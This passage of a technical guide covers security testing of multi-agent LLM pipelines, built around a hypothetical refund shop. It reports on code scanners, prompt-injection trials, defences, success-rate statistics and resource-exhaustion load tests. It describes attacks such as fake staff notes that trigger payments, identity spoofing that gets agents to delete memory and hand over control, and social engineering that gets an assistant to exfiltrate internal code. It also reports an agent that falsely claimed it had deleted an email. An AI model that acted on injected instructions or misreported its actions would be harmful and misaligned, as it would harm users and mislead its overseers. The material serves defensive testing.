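A bigger problem for the refund shop is that Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, while the fake staff note passes through the reader agent, the task record and the refund agent before it affects a payment. A general list of sinks is also unlikely to include the shop's own payment function, so the team would have to add it.

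A path in the code can also prove harmless when the agent runs. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines static analysis with trials on running agents. Its tool, AgentFuzz, first finds the sinks and the chains of calls that lead to them. A language model then writes requests meant to send the agent down one of those chains. AgentFuzz measures how close each request gets to the sink, adjusts the wording or the data, and tries again. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether that value arrives too.

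In 20 popular open-source agents, AgentFuzz found 828 places where the code calls a sink. It reported 34 flaws, all of which the researchers confirmed were exploitable. In one, a search tool took part of the text it received from the model and ran it as code. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that reports chains of calls from user input to a sink, found 10 real flaws in the same agents and raised 332 false alarms. In some of the false alarms, users had no control over the data that reached the sink. In others, LLMSmith had linked functions that don't call each other or had missed a sanitiser that the developers wrote themselves.

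### Checking the workflow graph

Other flaws come from how the steps connect. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that extracts the workflow graph from code written in any of four frameworks and runs six checks on it:

- The start can reach every exit.
- Every step that the start can reach can itself reach an exit.
- No step other than an exit leads nowhere.
- Every branch out of a routing step has a condition.
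- Every tool step names its tool.
- The graph contains a human approval step, if the team's policy requires one.

In their example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails and forgets to connect it to the sending step. Those emails stop at the drafting step without raising an error, and a test that used only urgent emails would still pass.

The shop would benefit from a stricter approval check that removes every human step from the graph and tests whether the start can still reach a sensitive tool. In the shop it can, because refunds of up to $100 skip approval by design. The reviewer then has to find where the code gets the amount it compares with the threshold. The check also depends on recognising human steps. In LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would miss an approval step called "manager_review".

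A workflow can pass all six checks and still contain an endless loop. The shop's cycle of incomplete records passes because every step in it can also lead to a payment and the end of the job. It fails the effective-bound test because nothing forces the job to leave the cycle.

Xavier and colleagues found that 5 of 18 workflows had structural defects and 10 had no human step. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes, so these figures don't measure how common the defects are.

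### A record that connects code to events

After an incident, a team needs to know what an agent did as well as what it could have done. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph record called Agent-BOM, named after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. The graph has two layers: one for the lasting parts of the system, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and one for the events of a run, which are inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for instance, which memory an agent read before it chose a tool.

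An auditor starts at a suspicious point, traces it back to its origin and forward to its effects, and checks permissions along the way. The record is meant to show where the risk entered, how it changed during the job, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why it led to a dangerous action, and what harm resulted. For a wrong refund at the shop, the auditor might trace the payment to a stored note about cracked kettles, and then trace the note to the email it came from.

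Li and colleagues built a version for an agent system called OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four attack scenarios. Reconstructing a chosen attack is easier than finding an unknown one. The recorded reasoning is text that the model wrote, so it may not be the real cause of the action.

### Tools that other people wrote

Reviewers have to check more than the pipeline's own code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. A general-purpose scanner found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The most common was credential exposure, such as a password left in the code, which affected 3.6%. A scanner built for MCP found tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, where a tool manipulates the model into a harmful action, often through the tool's description.

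These percentages depend heavily on the scanner. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of them as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results. A team that uses only a few tool servers will probably learn more from reading the servers' code, descriptions and permissions than from counting alerts.

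### Precision and the flaws a scanner misses

A scanner with high precision can still miss most flaws. One that reported a single obvious flaw and nothing else would have perfect precision. Missed flaws are much harder to count than false alarms because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software.

Hou and colleagues looked for failures that IAL-Scan had missed by comparing it with two AI-based searches, which found seven more. But those searches covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so only IAL-Scan was used on the other 6,285.

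Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one that was vulnerable. The agent stored the attacker's text while handling one message and passed it to the sink while handling the next. If the same proportion held for all unflagged sinks, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, compared with the 34 it found. One case is too few for a firm estimate, but it suggests that a tool with no false alarms can still miss a fair number of flaws.

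Researchers can also test a tool on flaws that others have already reported. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentLens* with an auditing tool that finds candidate paths in the code and then tries them on the running agent. The tool found 15 of 20 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw.

| Tool and source of the figures | Reports | Correct reports | Precision | Evidence about misses |
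|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan (Hou and colleagues) | 74 | 68 | 92% | 7 more found in 264 of 6,549 projects |
| Agent Audit (Zhang and colleagues) | 46 | 40 | 87% | Missed 2 of 42 flaws in its makers' test set |
| AgentFuzz (Liu and colleagues) | 34 | 34 | 100% | 1 of 83 sampled "safe" sinks was vulnerable |
| LLMSmith (Liu and colleagues) | 342 | 10 | 3% | Missed 25 of 35 known flaws |
| AgentLens on OpenClaw (Lv and colleagues) | 15 | 15 | 100% | Missed 5 of 20 known flaws |

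Results can also be much worse on unfamiliar code. Lv and colleagues ran Agent Audit and AgentFuzz on two real projects, Langflow and Aider, and checked the reports by hand. Agent Audit had no valid findings in Langflow and three in Aider. AgentFuzz had three in Langflow and none in Aider, where none of its 30 starting requests reached a sink. The researchers' own tool, AgentLens, found 11 in Langflow and 8 in Aider, though its lead may be partly due to their choice of test. Each of the older tools had no valid findings in a project where other tools found real flaws, so a team shouldn't take an empty report as proof that its code is safe.

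### A checklist for a team without these tools

A developer can apply the same ideas to a small pipeline by hand, with the code and the data-flow diagram side by side:

1. List every place where the pipeline can call a model, a tool or another agent. Include tool lists, handoffs, workflow edges and retry settings, where the framework makes the call.
2. Follow the steps forward from each entry point and write down every way back to an earlier step. Look at error handlers and at any code that returns a job to the queue.
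3. For each loop, write down what decides whether it continues. If the answer is a model's output, a tool's result or an error, look for a fixed limit on attempts, time or money.
4. Find where the code resets that limit. If the reset happens inside the loop, the limit doesn't cover it.
5. Start at each call that pays, deletes, sends or runs something, and trace its inputs backwards. Continue through stored records and memory until you reach either a trusted value or an outsider's text.
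6. Note the checks on each of those paths. Count only checks in code, and ignore instructions in a prompt.
7. Cross out the human approval steps and see which sensitive actions the pipeline can still reach.
8. Check that every step other than a deliberate end leads somewhere, including the steps that handle rare cases.

For the refund shop, step 4 would expose the turn limit that resets, and step 5 would trace the data path from the payment tool back to the customer's email.

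### Flaws outside the code

Even a loop with a sound limit can waste every iteration. An agent might search for the same missing order in ten different wordings, and the code would look the same as if each search had found something new. Hou and colleagues exclude this kind of failure when it isn't visible in the code. The limit may also be too high, since a cap of 5,000 iterations could still use up the budget.

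The live configuration can differ from the files under review. For example, someone may have raised a limit in production. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested tool servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard method of controlling access. 41.6% of the servers Padilla had confirmed disappeared within three days. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, also describes an unstable ecosystem, where a server can change but keep its name. A team should therefore record the exact version of each tool server it reviewed and compare it with the one in use.

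Like a diagram, code can't show how a model will respond to a particular text. Liu and colleagues found that developers often rely on prompts for protection, for example by telling an agent to reject risky requests. For 14 of the 34 flaws in their study, the researchers needed prompt injection or similar techniques to get past the model's defences, and they succeeded every time. A prompt's effectiveness may also change when the team switches models.

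## Attack trials: testing whether the boundaries hold

An attack trial sends hostile input through a running copy of the pipeline and records how often the agents act on it. A model may respond differently to the same text on different runs, so a useful trial needs repeated runs, a control and a definition of success that the team writes down beforehand.

### Turning one boundary into an experiment

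The team chooses which boundaries to attack from the table made during the design analysis. One candidate is the crossing from the task record to the refund agent, where a customer's fake staff note can trigger a payment.

The team first states what access the attacker has. In this trial, the attacker has an email address and one genuine past order, and can't see the task record or the agents' instructions. If the testers typed the fake note straight into the record, they would skip the reader agent. A payment would then show only that the refund agent acts on the note once it is in the record, which is useful to know but doesn't test whether this attacker could get it there.

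Next the team chooses a harmless marker. The fake note could promise a goodwill refund of $7.31 on a test order with no refund due, with the payment service in test mode. Nothing else in the order leads to that amount, so if it appears in the summary, the record or the payment log, the testers know it came from the note.

The success test should use the payment log and ignore the agent's own account of what it did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break live agents that had email, chat and control of their own machines. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local mail program, which cut off its own access to the mail, and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox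 on the provider's website.

It also helps to count how often the marker reaches each stage. Suppose that in 100 runs the fake note reaches the record 90 times, the refund agent accepts it 20 times, and the log shows 20 payments. The team then adds a check to the payment tool, and payments fall to zero, but the refund agent still accepts the note 20 times. Because the agent is as easy to fool as before, the next tool the shop gives it will need its own check.

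As a control, the team sends the same email without the note, just as many times, to measure how often an honest customer gets the right refund. The team repeats the control after every fix, because a shop that refused every refund would pass any attack trial.

Before each run, the testers reset the task record and the agent's memory so that a note saved in one run can't affect the next. To test the memory, they can leave it in place, plant a claim in one job and look for its effect in a later one. They also record the versions of the model, prompts and tools, because the result applies only to that combination.

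### What no successes in 100 trials means

Suppose the attack succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to ask how large p could be before a clean result would become a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 100 runs, the limit is 2.95%, so a pipeline that pays out on 3% of fake notes would still pass a 100-run test about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

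A 3% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep sending emails. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 3%, that is 26% after ten emails and 95% after a hundred.

Small counts can also make a fix look better than it is. If an attack works 5 times in 100 before a fix and once in 100 afterwards, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the fix did nothing.

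Repeated attacks are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's finding that a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries, but the measured success rate after 200 was 78.6%. Presumably the attacks succeeded quickly against some targets and hardly ever against others. A team therefore learns more from trying many different wordings a few times each than from sending one email 100 times. It should also measure how the success rate grows with the number of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

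Even a varied set of tests covers only the kinds of attack it includes. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. The user asked for a summary of a page on Rehberger's website. The site never told the agent to do anything harmful, but its responses led the agent, one plausible step at a time, to run the attacker's code.

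Both results can be right, because the 0.4% limit applies to attacks like the 72 in the test, and Rehberger's attack was different. This is why some developers test with an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach after each failure. Anthropic has tested its browser agent against one that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. A small team can do something similar by asking a colleague who has read the code, including the latest fix, to rewrite the email after every refusal.

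### How often injection works on 2026 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives the results of a public competition. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked against several model families and for 21 of the 41 behaviours that participants tried to cause.

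Figures for newer models come mostly from their developers. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises Anthropic's results for agents that use a web browser, and The Decoder gives Anthropic's later figures for Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a result that OpenAI published in October.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
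| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a browser | 80.4%, or 7.4% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a browser | 0.7%, or 0% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
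| Claude Opus 5 | Security firm Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of injection through outside content | 2.9% | Cross |

Models became much better at resisting attacks during 2026. But the attack success rate for a single model, Opus 4.6, ranged from 0% to about 80% depending on its surroundings, so none of these figures can replace a test of the refund shop. Opus 5's rate of zero comes from only 129 scenarios, which by the rule of three is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

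Attackers have kept up to some extent. The security company PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October 2026. Gray Swan runs its public competition repeatedly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists unintended financial transactions, the same problem the shop faces, among the harms that participants try to cause.

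### How the route and the architecture change the result

An injected instruction can enter a pipeline in several places, and a control that protects one may not protect another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) lists 14 routes. Three go through the user's input, four through the output or descriptions of tools, and four through messages between agents. The last three target the orchestrator's decisions, such as which agent gets a task or when a job ends.

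They tested every route on a six-agent pipeline that analyses financial documents, using 50 attack texts for each and revising those that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They then added four defences, first singly and then together:

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Agent messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
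| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The researchers used models from 2024 and reported the worst of three results for each route, so the top row is probably too pessimistic for a current pipeline. The differences between rows are more useful. Signing had no effect on attacks in text that arrived through tools, and the filters had no effect on attacks in messages between agents.

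However, a signature proves only which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. In the refund shop, the reader agent would still sign a summary containing the fake staff note, and the signature would be valid. Signing helps against forged messages, but catching a laundered claim requires checking its content or where it first came from.

All four defences together added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a job with 15 messages. The filter's false alarms may be a bigger problem than this delay. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and if that rate applied independently to each of 15 messages, nearly 30% of harmless jobs would have at least one false alarm. A team considering such a filter should run the clean control on complete jobs as well as single messages.

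The arrangement of the agents matters too. Hagag and colleagues showed this for harmful requests from users, and *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, showed it for attacks on the agents themselves. *Agent-Fence* tested eight agent designs using the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each agent worked through research questions with known answers over several turns while the researchers gradually introduced one of 14 classes of attack.

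A run counted as a security break if the log showed a violation such as an unauthorised tool call, a changed goal, or obedience to someone without the authority to give the order. A wrong answer counted only if the log showed that the attack caused it. The average break rate across the attacks ranged from 29% for a design built on LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Designs with wider tool access, more retries or less separation between planning, memory and tools did worse.

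The researchers also switched off features in two of the designs. Without lasting memory, breaches from poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. Removing retries made the agents less vulnerable to attacks that run up costs. Load tests measure this kind of attack directly.

Loosening the settings raised the rate of code execution abuse from 22% to 49%, and the rate of attacks on delegation between agents from 18% to 46%. But it changed the rate for poisoned documents by less than 10 points, so adjusting budgets and permissions seems unlikely to solve that problem. If the shop removed the refund agent's memory, it would close one boundary but lose everything the agent has learned about kettles and photos. Having staff approve each note before the agent saves it would keep most of the memory's benefit but take some of their time.

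The paper's ranking of attacks is doubtful because its figures for individual attacks aren't entirely consistent. It marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, a label that requires breaks in at least 30% of runs, but reports an average break rate below 20% for that attack. The comparison with and without memory is the easiest part for a teardown team to repeat on its own pipeline.

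### Checks that work after an agent has been fooled

A pipeline can survive a fooled agent if something outside the model checks the action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an agent was fooled and whether the unsafe action went through in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their pipeline, a supervisor written in ordinary code passes a task to a researcher agent, then to a validator agent that approves or rejects it, and then to an executor that changes a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each condition, and judged success by real changes to the database and files.

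In the first attack, the researchers forged approvals by replacing the validator with a compromised routine that approved everything. Every unsafe task went through. They then added two checks before the executor. One required a signed token, a digital pass that works once, for a single task. The other compared the requested action with a written policy. The two checks stopped every unsafe task, even though the validator was still compromised.

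To see which check was responsible, the researchers tested each alone against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy check stopped every attack, but the token stopped none because the attacker could use the key to sign false approvals. Tokens can still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key and so can't forge one, though the experiment didn't test that weaker attacker.

There were 72 attacks on unsafe tasks, so by the rule of three the real failure rate could be as high as about 4%. A better reason for confidence is that the policy check is code that never reads the attacker's text, so rewording the text can't affect it. The policy still has to be right, and in the main experiment it copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the results. A separate policy, a handwritten list of permitted actions and data, worked just as well, but the same team wrote both it and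 the tasks. A real shop's rules about goodwill refunds would be harder to write down.

The second attack hijacked the research stage by planting a fake approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions, with or without the checks. But the fake approval was so conspicuous that the validator blocked about half of the legitimate tasks (59% without the checks and 49% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance). A test that counted only unsafe actions would have missed this disruption.

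The same could happen to the shop if the refund agent treated any mention of staff as suspicious. Honest customers who had spoken to staff would then lose their refunds.

Safin and colleagues cut the share of wrongly blocked tasks from 49% to 7% by adding an observer, a model call that removes claims of prior approval before the validator reads the text. The validator then approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy check stopped all three. Occasional mistakes by the observer are acceptable because the safety of the payment, or in this case the database, doesn't depend on it. The observer may work less well on fake approvals that are less obvious.

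### When a name counts for more than evidence

A model acting as orchestrator has to decide which agent to believe, and it may rely on the name attached to a message. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,890 tasks, using orchestrators including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each orchestrator could delegate work to four agents, one of which had a hidden risky goal. The researchers varied each agent's displayed identity, such as whether it was shown as coming from the same model family as the orchestrator.

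The orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the models behind the agents also changed in the paper's worked examples.

Even when another agent contradicted the risky answer with better evidence, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average. Asking all four agents reduced how often the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 64% to 34%, but the risk still spread in nearly as many tasks, a drop of only five percentage points. The timing of corrections mattered more. The risk spread in 13% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before any agent acted, compared with 57% when it did so later.

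Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one of the orchestrators, Minimax-M3, on three software frameworks. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measures, including how well the agents did their work. But it didn't reliably prevent damage, since the score for harm at the end of the job rose slightly on two of the three frameworks. Verifying the identities raised that score on all three, probably because a verified label is even more persuasive. Requiring a check before any change had mixed results. On the framework where the delays were worst, hiding identities increased the time per task from 153 to 270 seconds, and checking first increased it to 341. Another AI model assigned the scores, which agreed fairly well with experts' scores on a sample.

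A team can run a small version of this trial by swapping the agents' names in the task record and leaving the contents alone. If the refund agent's decisions change, it is relying on the name.

People's names cause similar trouble. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers' attempts to impersonate an agent's owner failed. In one, a researcher took the owner's display name on Discord, the chat service the agents used, but the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was different. The researcher then opened a private channel with the same display name, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. This time the agent accepted the impostor as its owner and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative control.

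Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions so that it carries over to new channels. Code that checks the sender's ID against the owner's before any administrative command would be safer, since it doesn't rely on the agent following its instructions. An owner would have to register a new account before using it to send such commands.

### What open-ended attackers find

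Scripted trials measure how often a known attack works. Researchers with two weeks and no script are better at finding unlisted attacks, but their results can't show how often those attacks work. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were also easier targets than a well-run team's agents should be, because the experiment let untrusted people talk to them directly, which their framework's security guidance warns against.

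One agent refused to give a stranger a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead. A test that checked only whether the agent refused the first request would have recorded a pass. The team should judge whether an attack succeeded by its outcome, in this case private data reaching an outsider, and try several ways of producing that outcome.

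Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its chat server and to save a link to them in its memory. The rules stayed on a website where the researcher could edit them, and the researcher later added instructions to remove members or to get other agents to shut down. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher used the refusals to reword the rules, and the agent eventually complied in every case. Saving a reviewed copy instead of a link would have kept later edits from reaching the agent, but each legitimate change would have needed a new review.

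Some attacks failed, but one of them still exposed a flaw. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that a thief controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the email, then confirmed their decision by asking that same Discord account whether it was genuine. If the warning had been true, they would have been asking the thief. Rejecting the email was correct in this case, but only someone reading the transcript could tell that their check was worthless.

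Professional testers have found similar weaknesses inside companies. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an assessment from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. The testers targeted an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and had legitimate access to them. They convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside repository they controlled on GitHub. GitHub, a code-hosting site, was on the company's list of approved domains. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to the testers' account.

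The assistant stayed within its permissions and the network rule worked as written, but the rule approved a whole domain, which included the attacker's account. A narrower rule would let the assistant send code only to named repositories, using only company-issued credentials. Developers would then have to register a partner's repository before sharing anything with it. The refund shop faces a similar trade-off with its payment tool. Refunding only the card that paid would stop a misled agent from paying a stranger, but a customer who has since closed that account would have to wait for staff to handle the refund.

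## Load tests: finding the paths that exhaust money, memory and time

A load test runs a copy of the pipeline on heavy or awkward work and measures how much money, memory and time it uses before something stops it. Attack trials can completely miss excessive resource use. For example, if the refund agent looks up the same order 200 times and then correctly refuses to pay, the payment log shows no problem, even though handling the request may have cost the shop more than the kettle did.

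### Tracing each resource to whatever halts it

The team starts by listing everything the pipeline can run out of. For each resource, it records who can trigger its use, when the pipeline gives it back and what halts the use. Before any repairs, the refund shop's list looks like this:

| Resource | Who can trigger its use | When it becomes free again | What halts the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and money | Anyone who sends an email | Never | Ten turns per agent, but the count resets on every trip |
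| Worker slots | Anyone who sends an email | When the job ends | Nothing, if the job loops |
| The model provider's rate limit | All jobs together | After the provider's time window | The provider, which then rejects honest jobs' calls too |
| Memory | Anyone whose text makes a record or tool result longer | When the code drops the data | The machine runs out |
| Disk | Customers who attach photos, and the pipeline's own logs | When someone deletes the files | The disk fills up |
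| Staff time | Anyone who asks for more than $100 | When staff decide | Nothing |

In the memory and disk rows, the only thing that halts the use is the failure itself.

A limit can also protect one resource and leave another exposed. Suppose the shop has ten workers and gives every job a 30-minute deadline. Ten emails with invalid order numbers will still occupy all the workers for half an hour, and someone who sends one such email every three minutes can keep nearly all of them busy all day. The deadline caps the money spent on each email but doesn't protect the other customers. The shop could protect them by limiting repeat trips to two of the ten workers.

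The limits have to hold whatever the model does, so the team can test them without a model. It replaces the model with a short script that always asks for another tool call, puts the payment service in test mode and watches what stops the job. This test costs almost nothing and covers the worst case for the number of calls. Runs with the real model then show how close ordinary emails come to the limits. For these runs, the team sets a hard spending cap on the test account, raises the volume in steps and mixes in legitimate requests to see how many customers still get the right refund.

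### Why long loops cost more than in proportion

A model needs the earlier conversation in order to continue it, so each call normally reads the whole history again. Suppose the first call reads P tokens and each turn adds T more. The second call reads P + T, the third reads P + 2T, and n calls together read

nP + T × n(n − 1)/2

If the first turn has 8,000 input tokens and each later turn has 2,000 more than the one before, a run of n turns uses 8,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) input tokens in total. A 20-turn run uses 540,000 and a 200-turn run uses 41.4 million, about 77 times as many for ten times the turns. At $3 per million tokens, the input cost rises from $1.62 to $124.

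*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and shows the effect in a small experiment. An agent searched a three-page document with 400 tokens of padding added to the first page. Each of the next three model calls read between 404 and 407 extra tokens, even though the later pages had no padding. With padding on every page, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214.

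The growth ends when the history fills the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. In the example above, the 200th call alone would read 406,000 tokens. When the window is full, some pipelines fail with an error, while others shorten the history and carry on. Shortening keeps each call from getting more expensive, but it also removes the error that would have ended the loop.

Prompt caching lowers the price because providers may charge less for the opening part of a request if they have recently processed the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, 20 turns cost as much as 95,400 full-price tokens, and 200 turns cost as much as 4.5 million. The longer job's bill falls by 89%, but it is still about 47 times the shorter job's bill. Caches also expire, so if a job waits an hour for staff approval, the provider may charge full price for its history again.

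Caching can also distort a load test. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 14.7% of the input came from the cache when a budget policy ran first, and 42.7% when the same policy ran second. A team comparing two designs should therefore vary the order in which they run and count tokens as well as dollars.

### Retries at several levels

Static analysis can find a retry with no limit, but limits that each look sensible in their own file can multiply across levels. Suppose the shop's payment library tries each request up to four times, the tool function calls the library up to four times, and the orchestrator runs the step up to four times. If the payment service is down, a single refund makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. The extra requests may also prolong the outage.

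Model calls multiply in the same way. Three passes through the shop's loop, at up to 20 calls each, allow 60 calls. If the library that contacts the model tries each call four times, the provider may receive 240 requests.

To test this, the team makes a fake payment service return errors and counts the requests that reach it. The team counts them at the service because inner retries often don't appear in the agents' logs. The usual fix is to let only one level retry and have the others pass the error up. Alternatively, all levels can share a single count of attempts in the task record.

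### Memory and disk that never come back

Money is gone once the shop spends it, but memory and disk space can be reused if the code releases them. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* classifies an agent's stored data by whether the agent releases it at the end of a turn, at the end of a chat session, or never. To exhaust memory that the agent frees after every turn, an attacker needs one enormous request. Data kept for a session can build up over many modest requests, and data that the agent never deletes can build up over any number of sessions.

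A limit per session can fail if files remain after the session ends. One agent in the study downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. It allowed about ten turns per session, and a 30-second timeout kept each download to roughly 300 MB, so a session could add about 3 GB. Nothing deleted the files afterwards, so four sessions would fill a 10 GB disk. Halving the number of turns would only raise the number of sessions an attacker needed to seven. Even the 300 MB cap may not hold, because the timeout setting in the agent's Python download library only limits the wait for the next piece of data, so a server that keeps sending data can continue past 30 seconds.

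The researchers built a tool, AgentDoS, that finds such flaws in two phases. The first examines the code:

1. It finds operations that add data to memory, parse web pages or write to disk.
2. It looks for code that releases the data after a turn or when a session closes, which gives the data's lifetime.
3. It discards operations that users can't influence or that already have a size check.

The second phase runs the agent:

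4. A language model reads the agent's instructions and the relevant code, then writes ordinary requests that should reach the operation, such as a request to download a file.
5. AgentDoS scores each request on how close it came to the operation and how much memory or disk it used. For data with a longer lifetime, it measures what remains after the chat ends.
6. The model rewrites the best requests to use more. AgentDoS sends them in one session or in fresh sessions, depending on the data's lifetime, until the agent stops responding or 20 minutes pass.

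The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents on small machines, typically with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk. AgentDoS found 36 new flaws in 16 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed all of them. Fifteen of the flaws have CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The tests took about six hours and $44 in model fees per agent, so a small team could afford something similar. AgentFuzz, the earlier tool that steers text inputs towards dangerous calls, found only three of these flaws. Its requests often reached the right operation but didn't use enough memory or disk to cause a failure.

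AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 flaws in a benchmark, a recall of 94.7%, but its true recall could easily be nearer to half. The researchers built the benchmark from the flaws the two tools had found, plus two more they found by checking 103 unflagged operations by hand. Those 103 were only about 5% of the unflagged operations. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed nearly 40, slightly more than it found. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

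The missed flaws are useful for designing tests. One agent deleted its working folder after every chat, but a specially written file name could place a download outside that folder, where the clean-up would not remove it. A load test should therefore measure disk use after the clean-up has run.

The log should also record how much each sender has used in total. Without these totals, an attacker can fill the disk almost to its limit and leave, and anyone reading the log may blame the next customer, whose photo causes the failure.

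AutoGPT, one of the agents in the study, now limits each download to 100 MB and each run's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. If it didn't delete the folder, the 1 GB limit would fail the same way as the session limit. Ten jobs running at once could still need 10 GB, so the queue has to hold jobs back if the disk is smaller than that.

In the five best-known agents, 62% of the operations whose data the agent never released served developers' purposes, such as logging. Logs need different treatment because the shop uses them to settle refund disputes. It should move old logs to separate storage with its own limit.

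### Attacks on the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone cheaply triggers computing work that the victim has to pay for. The term comes from cloud services that charge by use. The pipeline may keep giving correct answers, so the bill may be the first sign of trouble. A fault can have the same effect without an attacker, as with the runaway agent that caused a $50,000 cloud bill.

Much of the research concerns tools that other people control. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) describes a malicious tool server whose calls each look reasonable but together form a cycle. Making each step shorter doesn't solve the problem, because the number of steps can account for most of the cost.

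Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested a similar attack in a simulator. They changed the text of tool servers so that an agent had to call a tool several times, each time with a long, useless argument, before it received the real result. Across six models and two benchmarks, the attack succeeded and the agent still answered correctly in 76 to 96% of runs. The reported 658-fold increase in cost refers to output tokens for one model on one benchmark, which rose from an average of 87 per query to 57,255. Another model produced more tokens, about 90,000, but this was only a 95-fold increase because its normal answers were longer. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same hardware, which matters to teams that host their own models.

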